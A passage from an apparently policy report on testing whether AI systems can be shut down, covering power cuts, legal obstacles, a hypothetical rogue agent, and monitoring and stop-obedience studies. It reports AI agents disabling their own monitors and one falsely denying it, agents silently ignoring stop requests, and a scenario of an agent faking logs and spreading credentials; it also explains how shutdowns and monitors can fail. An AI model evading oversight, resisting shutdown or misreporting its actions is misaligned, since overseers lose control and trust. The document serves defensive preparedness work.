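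| The model | Developer | Every service built on the model | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Chips and servers | Data centre operator | Other customers' work on the same machines | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Other traffic on the same connections | One connection is missed |
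| Grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Everything in the building that has no backup power | Backup generators start, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Most of these points allow both narrow and broad actions. A network company can block one address or disconnect thousands, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A narrow action does less damage, but someone has to know which address or chip the system is using.

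Some companies already sell narrow controls. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, an agent or a customer's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The product blocks the credentials the agent needs, and the company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. The hardest test of this readiness claim would be an agent that had created its own credentials.

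Control could also be built into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to include the technology.

Broad actions do more harm as more services depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than safeguards are developing. An official who cut the power to a data centre might stop a dangerous agent but also software that a hospital or water company needed that day.

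Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, and who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how to contact that person or organization and how to verify that the action worked. An official with full legal authority could still lose hours finding the right person to call.

### A rogue agent in a rented data centre

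Colgan and colleagues examine whether American authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They imagine a moderately dangerous agent running on identifiable machines. They set aside threats to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where companies rent space for their computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but the developer has no control over the agent or its hardware, so it can't shut the agent down.

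Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows none of this, because the agent feeds it false logs.

A shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls would not cover this agent. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply to a firm of that size.

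Cutting the power becomes relevant only if the milder responses fail. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the agent has compromised the developer's systems, or because nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable agent could cause all of these problems by deceiving or coercing the people involved, or by tampering with the systems that would carry out their orders. The agent would then be a common cause of failure, so another safeguard that it could also disable would add little protection.

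### Why cutting the power might not work

The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They include difficulty finding the agent, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and which institutions would act.

Finding the agent is difficult partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Some agents may also be able to move to other machines faster than anyone could detect them and order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down machines is unlikely to work against those agents.

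Backup power is a more basic problem, because data centres have batteries and generators so that a power cut doesn't stop them. According to the white paper, on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. This was good for the data centres' customers, but the same result would be a failure for someone trying to stop an agent. Better-tested generators would make a grid disconnection even less effective.

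A cooperative operator could keep its backup generators off, but it could also switch off the servers. Cutting grid power is mainly useful when the operator refuses or can't be reached, and in those cases the generators would probably start.

During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, covers disconnecting large electricity users during grid emergencies. A data centre that switches to its own generators relieves the grid as much as one that shuts down, so a successful test of such a disconnection would not show that the computers had stopped.

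Backup systems can also fail. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in AI's power use are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Some data centres might therefore shut down soon after losing grid power, but an official could hardly rely on that.

### The legal obstacles

Even if a power cut would work, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully order one quickly. If private companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to ask a judge to order the data centre's operator to shut down, which would take time. Forcing network companies to disconnect the agent would be no easier, because every connection would have to be cut and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both.

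Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law was not written for an industrial site that must be disconnected urgently, or for a computing facility whose autonomous activity harms people thousands of miles away. By the time officials had a court order, an AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

The white paper is a legal analysis, so it can't show how officials would behave under pressure. They might act first and defend themselves in court later, especially if hospitals were already affected. But a utility's staff would have to disconnect a paying customer on a legally doubtful order, and some would probably ask their lawyers first. The white paper fairly criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and paying less attention to how anyone would do it.

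### Two models withdrawn in one evening

The federal government has already forced a developer to withdraw its most advanced models, using export law instead of electricity law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

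On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The public record gives a rough timeline, in Eastern time:

- **5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
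- **8:50 p.m.** Anthropic's status page announced the suspension, according to IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages.
- **9:26 p.m.** Amazon Web Services, which also offers the models, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).
- **11:04 p.m.** The software company Notion announced that it had disabled Fable 5 in its product, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

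Anthropic's notice therefore came about three and a half hours after the order, and Amazon's just over four hours after it. Access may have ended somewhat earlier or later than the notices. Both intervals also include the time Anthropic needed to read the order and decide how to comply.

The suspension affected Anthropic's chatbot, its coding and office tools, and the interface that other companies use to build products, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic's other models kept running, which gave some customers a fallback. Notion's personal agent lost access to Fable 5, but custom agents set up to use that model switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

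The models had been public for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would probably cause much more disruption. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would also have removed Notion's fallback.

The government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after about 18 days. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter was a narrow replacement for a very broad measure, but it took more than two weeks to prepare.

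### Why a willing developer is an easy case

In one respect, the June withdrawal was better evidence than most drills in other industries. The order arrived late on a Friday and took effect immediately, so it worked much like an unannounced test. Within an evening, Anthropic reached a decision, disabled both models and got a cloud partner to act, while publicly disagreeing with the order.

However, the order only required Anthropic to restrict people's access to the models, which is a much smaller task than a full shutdown. Anthropic did not have to stop every copy inside the company or halt any training, and its American employees could legally have continued to use the models.

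The withdrawal was easy in other ways too. Anthropic knew which services offered the models and had working relationships with the companies that ran them. Nobody had to search for hidden copies, and there is no sign that either model tried to keep running. In the Brown scenario, by contrast, the developer has no control over the agent, and the firm that controls it is reading false logs.

A developer that expected to lose a large part of its revenue might also behave differently. Anthropic could comply first and argue afterwards, because it still had the models and could hope to restore them. It would have had a stronger reason to delay if the order had been permanent or had covered everything it sold.

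The evidence that access ended is mostly self-reported. Government researchers tested Fable's safeguards, but neither of Anthropic's statements describes an outside check that the models had become unavailable everywhere. Customers would have noticed if the chatbot still offered Fable 5, so a large failure is unlikely, but a forgotten internal service could have kept running without their noticing.

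OpenAI has stopped a training run, which the June order did not require Anthropic to do. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". This is good evidence that OpenAI can interrupt training and resume it later, but weak evidence of how quickly it could do so in an emergency, because the company paused voluntarily and chose when to do it.

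### OpenAI's alarm, and the agents that weakened it

OpenAI overhauled its procedure for detecting and stopping dangerous agents after the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

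Pausing by default is a sensible rule, because staff will stop the agent even if they can't agree on what is happening. But the 30 minutes cover only the decision. Axios doesn't report how long the pause takes or what share of an agent's copies it reaches. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases, which would remove the delay but leave out the person who might recognise a false alarm.

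OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, staff would have had ample time to intervene. But the company made this judgement after the attack, when it already knew the details.

In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened this kind of monitoring during internal coding work. On 3 October, one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

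OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent that was moving a program removed the program's monitor to match another version of the code, then falsely told the user it had not. In several other cases, agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

OpenAI has not settled whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. The first explanation has some support, because both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting what the agents will do next, but less for an emergency procedure that starts with an alert, because without the alert the 30 minutes never begin, whatever the agent's motive. After the false denial, staff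 also can't settle the matter by asking the agent.

Neither news report explains how OpenAI detected the two cases. If a separate automatic check caught them, the company had a working backup safeguard. If an engineer noticed them by chance, there could be many similar cases still undetected. OpenAI is trying to make monitoring harder for its models to disable. The obvious remedy is to run the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it.

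### What developers have published about rehearsals

Developers' accounts of their emergency measures contain much more about detection than about drills. Axios describes the procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic without mentioning a rehearsed shutdown, and Anthropic's two statements on the June withdrawal do not mention one either. The companies may well hold private drills, as large technology firms do for other failures, but these accounts include no results for outsiders to examine, such as how long a shutdown took or how many copies it missed.

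Anthropic has published results for its monitoring, which is only the first step in stopping an AI system. For a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, it ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time and never caught 20, according to Axios. The headline result was that monitoring caught 50% of the malicious behaviour.

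That percentage seems to count an attack as caught if the monitor detected it at least once in ten attempts. The other 12 attacks were caught between one and nine times each, so the monitor succeeded in between 92 and 188 of the 400 trials, or 23% to 47%. A real attack might give the monitor only one chance. The attacks were meant to be difficult, so the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour could be much higher.

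METR, the nonprofit evaluator, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. As in the simulated attacks on European banks, outsiders tried to defeat a working defence. The exercise tested whether Anthropic would notice a dangerous agent, but not whether the company could then stop every copy of it.

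## Indicators that an AI shutdown capacity works

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress sent the company a letter asking when the agent began trying to bypass security, when it reached the internet, when OpenAI first learned of the incident and when it fully stopped the agent (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A company could be fast at one of these stages and fail at another. "We could shut it down" therefore combines several claims about readiness, and a test of one is poor evidence for the rest.

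### Seven things that have to go right

For a shutdown to work, someone has to notice the danger, and a person or an automatic rule has to order the shutdown. The order has to reach whoever controls the machines, the system has to stop, and someone has to confirm that it did. Essential services have to keep running while it is off. Finally, staff have to restart the system without bringing back the problem.

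| Part | Indicator and unit | Who could observe it | Result that would refute the claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hours from the first dangerous action to an alert that someone reads | Outside team that stages a harmless imitation of the danger | Nobody notices within the stated time | Timestamps requested by Congress |
| Decision | Minutes from the alert to a pause or a documented false alarm | Embedded assessor with access to the alert log | The deadline passes with neither | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
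| Reaching operators | Percentage of operators who receive and authenticate an order within 15 minutes | Regulator who sends the order at a random hour | Fewer respond than the company claimed, or one obeys a forged order | Adapted from nuclear exercises |
| Stopping | Percentage of stop requests that agents disobey; percentage of copies and training runs that stop; minutes until the last one does | Witness at the developer or data centre | More disobey, or fewer stop, than the company claimed | Published for agents' obedience, adapted from other live tests for the rest |
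| Confirming | Percentage of stopped copies that an outside measurement confirms | Data centre operator or inspector | A copy is still running after the developer reports success | Methods from the AI Kill Switch Act, new percentage |
| Essential services | Percentage of dependent services that stay within their impact tolerance | Each service's own regulator | A service breaches its tolerance or secretly keeps using the AI | Adapted from British banking rules |
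| Restart | Hours to restore service; number of safeguards missing afterwards | Embedded assessor | Monitoring is off, or the stopped agent resumes its task | Adapted from Meta's data centre drills |

The obedience rate comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The adapted indicators are suggestions, not established measures for AI, and the 15-minute limit is an example.

Detection time has to be measured from the first dangerous action. If a company measures from its own first alert, it could report a ten-minute response time even though an agent had worked unnoticed for a week. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes tracking both theoretical warning signs and documented evidence that they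 have occurred. The documented cases would be a good starting point for choosing what a detection test should imitate.

A drill will probably make decisions look faster than they would be in an emergency, because staff in a drill don't expect to lose revenue or their jobs over the decision. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that people might not press a working shutdown button, and cites the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman as a warning. Testers can address this by not telling the staff on duty that the alert is a test, as European banks do with their defenders, while a small control team stands ready to intercept the shutdown order. Governments may also make the decision. According to The Next Web (2026), the European Commission has been able to require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model from the EU market since 2 August 2026.

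The contact test should cover different kinds of incident, because each may involve different operators. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that blocking an account or a network address could stop a malicious customer, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures at once. A company that has practised only for a malicious customer may not have the telephone numbers of the operators it would need to contact about an escaped agent.

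The U.S. House of Representatives bill would allow confirmation through telemetry (the data a system reports about its own operation), audits and inspections. Telemetry from the developer would be weak evidence if the agent could falsify it. A data centre operator can measure network traffic and power use independently, but would have to measure each machine separately, because one server left running would barely change the total for a large building.

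### Why 95% at each step is not enough

The first five parts form a chain, from detection to confirmation. If each part succeeds 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95^5). These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published success rates for all five parts.

The result changes less than one might expect if the failures are not independent. The chain would succeed 75% of the time if the five kinds of failure never happened together, and 95% of the time if they always did. A common cause of failure does much more damage to backups, where one success is enough, than to a chain, where every link must hold.

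For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each independent step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. Under the zero-failure formula, supporting that claim for a single step with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. Weekly tests would take almost six years to reach that number, but automatic daily tests of one component could reach it in ten months. Companies would still need to test the entire chain sometimes, because component tests can miss faults in the handovers between steps, as they did with the looping audio in the Emergency Alert System.

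### Whether agents stop when told to

Biyani and colleagues measured how AI agents respond to an order to stop, which is one part of the stopping step. They took recordings of agents doing software work, cut each recording at various points and inserted a request to stop. The model being tested could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature before deciding. They ran 63,000 such trials across seven models.

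The models disobeyed 0.8% of requests to stop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, they disobeyed 1.4%. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some agents kept going even after they had verified the request's signature, often explaining that the task came first or was nearly finished.

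Most agents that disobeyed on the two benchmarks kept working without announcing a refusal. A company that counted only explicit refusals would miss most of the failures.

An agent also has to ignore fake stop requests, or an attacker could use them to disable it. In a separate experiment without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. But Fable 5 disobeyed 23% of genuine unsigned requests on the command-line tasks, compared with none when it could check signatures. A developer should report both error rates, because it could lower either one by raising the other.

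If a company told 10,000 agents to stop and 1.4% ignored the instruction, 140 would still be working. Operators therefore need a way to stop the underlying process from outside, which this experiment did not test. It recorded the models' replies, and a reply of "terminate" doesn't prove that anything stopped. It also began when the request arrived, so it would not have detected an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one.

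### Fifty-nine sites and the ones nobody listed

Coverage is the share of systems a shutdown order can reach, out of all those that should stop. Suppose a national register lists 3,000 sites that can run advanced AI models. An inspector orders 59 of them, chosen at random, to stop, and all 59 do. The inspector can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of registered sites would stop under the same conditions.

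The remaining 5% could still be 150 sites. That might be acceptable if the aim is to reduce total AI activity, but not if it is to stop an agent that could survive at just one of them. The sites also differ in size, so a regulator worried about computing power should weight the sample by the number of chips. The calculation also works only if the sites are drawn at random, because 59 volunteers would probably be better prepared than the average site.

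The result applies only to registered sites. If the register contained 80% of sites, the test would support a claim about only 76% of all sites (0.95 × 0.80). If nobody knew how complete the register was, no national figure would be justified, however many registered sites passed.

Inspectors could estimate how complete the register is by comparing it with a second list compiled independently, for example from utilities' records of large grid connections. If 80 of 100 sites on the second list were also in the register, the register would be roughly 80% complete. That estimate would be too high if both lists tended to miss the same places, such as small rented server rooms.

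### Building an inventory

An inventory has to cover both the chips and the model copies running on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines an "Off Switch" for AI as all the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt it on demand. By that definition, the switch includes the inventory as well as the command that stops a server.

The technology for a register of chips is fairly mature. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded dozens of possible measures by technological readiness:

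- **No technological hurdles:** tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, inspecting data centres periodically, and monitoring them continuously.
- **Significant effort needed:** moving AI computing into a small number of registered data centres, and deciding which data centres need monitoring.
- **No functional prototype:** chips with secure hardware that reports their location, and controls on consumer computers.

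These grades date from July 2025, and the researchers call them preliminary. The grades cover only the technology. Governments could inspect data centres with existing equipment, but they would need legal access and, for sites abroad, an agreement with the other country. Barnett and colleagues urge governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally soon because tracking will become harder with time. A register that began with new shipments would miss every chip already sold.

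Model copies are harder to count because a model is a set of files that can be copied without moving any hardware. A developer can list the copies it runs and those it has licensed to others, but not stolen copies or all the downloads of an open-weight model. A useful list would give each copy's location, its operator, the person who can stop it and the date of the last successful shutdown test.

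Inspectors should check a company's list of running copies of an AI system in both directions. If they pick entries from the list and visit the machines, they will find copies that have moved or no longer exist. If they pick machines at random and check what is running on them, they can find copies missing from the list, which matter more for a shutdown. A company is less likely to do the second check itself, because its staff would naturally start from their own records.

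An inventory helps little if an agent has spread to machines that aren't on it. Barnett and colleagues think an agent confined to a few data centres would be relatively easy to shut down once somebody had located it, for instance by its network address. If copies were running on personal computers or across a network of hijacked machines, finding them could be "effectively impossible". Identity checks by cloud providers and payment services could make it harder for an agent to spread that far.

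### When the system may recognise the test

When a diesel generator is tested, only its crew can know that it is a drill. AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use themselves, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that it had become more common and had made testing before release less reliable.

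*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from several developers. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs that they recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These signs were more common than explicit remarks about being tested, so reading only what a model writes would understate how often it recognises a test.

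The newest models seem more prone to letting test awareness influence their choices. Anthropic reported that test awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

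Studies of the effect on behaviour disagree:

- OpenAI and Apollo Research changed models' reasoning directly. Suppressing thoughts about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such thoughts reduced it.
- In simulated robot tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found unsafe behaviour in 24% of the episodes in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same tendency. This is only a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence on outcomes.
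- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

The OpenAI and Apollo experiment deserves the most weight here because it changed the supposed cause and measured covert behaviour, which is closer to resisting shutdown than answering questions is. The effect probably exists in some models, but its size in shutdown tests is unknown. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

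Running more tests of the same kind doesn't show whether a model behaves worse in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, where the acceptable limit is 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, its rate there is 25%, which is over the limit however precisely the tests measured the 5%. They also prove that a single average over both settings can't reveal the gap. A model that misbehaves in every test but never in real use has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

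A shutdown programme should treat failures in tests as firm evidence and successes as provisional. An agent that resists a stop order in a test has shown that it can resist, but one that obeys may still resist under other conditions.

Tests should also be more realistic. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. For the recorded sessions with real developers, the average estimate was 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it. For the two benchmarks, it was above 0.9 even before the request. A reference set of transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the judges rated the developer sessions about as natural as genuine ones. However, the models under test might respond to different clues than the judges did. Stop requests themselves apparently make a transcript look like a test, perhaps because they are rare in ordinary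 work.

Developers could reduce that problem by counting real stops. They already interrupt agents and retire old models for ordinary reasons, and each of these events shows, without a staged test, whether the system stops. Where a staged test is necessary, the tester can give the system the same task in an obvious test and in an ordinary-looking setting, then publish the difference in results.

Some parts of the shutdown chain depend much less on what the model infers about its situation. Cutting a server's power stops the model running on it regardless, provided the model can't reach the controls or copy itself elsewhere first. Tests of operators, credentials and machines can therefore remain mostly useful even if tests of the model's obedience become unreliable. Detection falls in between, because what there is to detect depends on the model's behaviour.

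*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists evaluations that resist this kind of awareness among the most urgent research topics. Until researchers develop them, a statement such as "the agent obeyed 99% of orders in recorded developer sessions" is easier to defend than "the agent obeys 99% of orders".

### Running without the AI

An official may hesitate to order a shutdown if nobody knows what else will stop. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some tasks, such as driving, must pass to another system when an AI is switched off. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. Hospitals and water companies should also switch their AI off for a few hours and measure how much of their normal work they can still do.

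The test should remove everything that could fail together. A fallback to another model from the same developer, like Notion's in June, would also fail under an order covering the whole company. A service could instead switch to another developer's model, to ordinary software or to people.

Each fallback option can run out of capacity. If three developers each serve a third of a region's essential users and one shuts down, the other two would each need 50% more capacity immediately. If every customer tested switching developers on a different day, all the tests could succeed even though switching together in a real shutdown would fail. Manual work can also fall short, since a dispatcher who has relied on AI for two years may be slow with the old procedure, and there may no longer be enough dispatchers. Tests should therefore include many services at the same time and last long enough for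 a change of shift.

### From one server to a whole region

A programme could begin with tests that customers would hardly notice and expand as systems pass them. The schedule below is a sketch based on practices in other industries.

| Stage | What stops | Notice | Fallback | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | One agent, account or server | None | None needed | Daily |
| One service | One model, for a small share of its users | A one-week window | Automatic switch to another model | Monthly |
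| Communications | Nothing; officials and companies pass on a simulated order | A one-month window | Talked through | Twice a year |
| One developer | Every copy of one model, and one training run | A one-month window | Another developer's model, ordinary software or staff | Yearly |
| One region | All participating AI services for the region's customers | A window of several weeks, with the hour secret | In use at every essential service | Every two or three years |

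From the second stage on, someone from outside the company should choose the hour within the window and watch the test. The usual limits on damage would apply, such as a cap on affected users and a rule for stopping the test early. A service without a working fallback should stay out of the regional test but count as a failure, as exempted services do at Google.

The direct cost is modest. A company that earns $500 million a year from a system, the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, takes in about $57,000 an hour. Interrupting service to a tenth of its users for an hour would put less than $6,000 of revenue at risk. For a company with a hundred times that revenue, a complete one-hour stop would risk about $5.7 million. Pausing a training run that costs $100 million over 100 days would waste about $42,000 of computing per hour, plus any work since the last saved copy. Customers' losses would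 probably be much larger, but nobody can estimate them well until the smaller stages have shown which services depend on which models.

Someone would also have to set common definitions, or each company could decide for itself what counts as a copy or a stop. According to McEachran, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill introduced in September 2026, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards could include the indicators. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols. Officials could practise such protocols during the communications stage.

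### Objections

Many businesses will object to the disruption. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported concerns about business continuity within days of the federal bill's introduction. Disruption is a strong argument against starting with a regional test. Such a test could also injure someone if a hospital overestimated its fallback, so organisers shouldn't hold one until each essential service has passed its own test. But disruption is a weak argument against the early stages, because a customer who can't cope with a planned hour without AI would be in serious trouble during an unplanned outage, and those will happen with or without tests.

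Good results could also create false confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A minister who hears that a shutdown test succeeded may not ask how many copies of the model were missing from the inventory. Publishing coverage next to every success rate and defining failure before the test begins would help. Officials could still misunderstand the results, but they can also be overconfident when they have no test results.

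Companies may prefer to keep their results secret. OpenAI answered the August letter without supplying a log of the Hugging Face hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. Casar, one of the members who had requested information, called the company's unwillingness to provide it "deeply concerning". Full logs can contain customers' data and details that would help an attacker, so a company may have good reasons to withhold them from the public. It has much weaker reasons to withhold the time an agent stopped or the percentage of copies an order reached. Regulators could see the logs in confidence while the public sees the times and percentages.

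The hardest objection is that building and testing a switch creates a new target. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the federal bill, arguing that the switch itself would be the danger. An attacker who learned how to send a valid order could disable services across a country, and a published list of failed tests would show where to try. Centralisation increases the risk, so it is safer for each developer to keep its own authenticated controls than for the government to hold one master switch. Testers should send forged orders as well as real ones, and companies should have time to repair a weakness before anyone publishes it. A fixed deadline, such as the 120 days that American responders get to correct the most serious failures in nuclear exercises, would prevent a company from using the repair as a reason to keep the result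 secret indefinitely.
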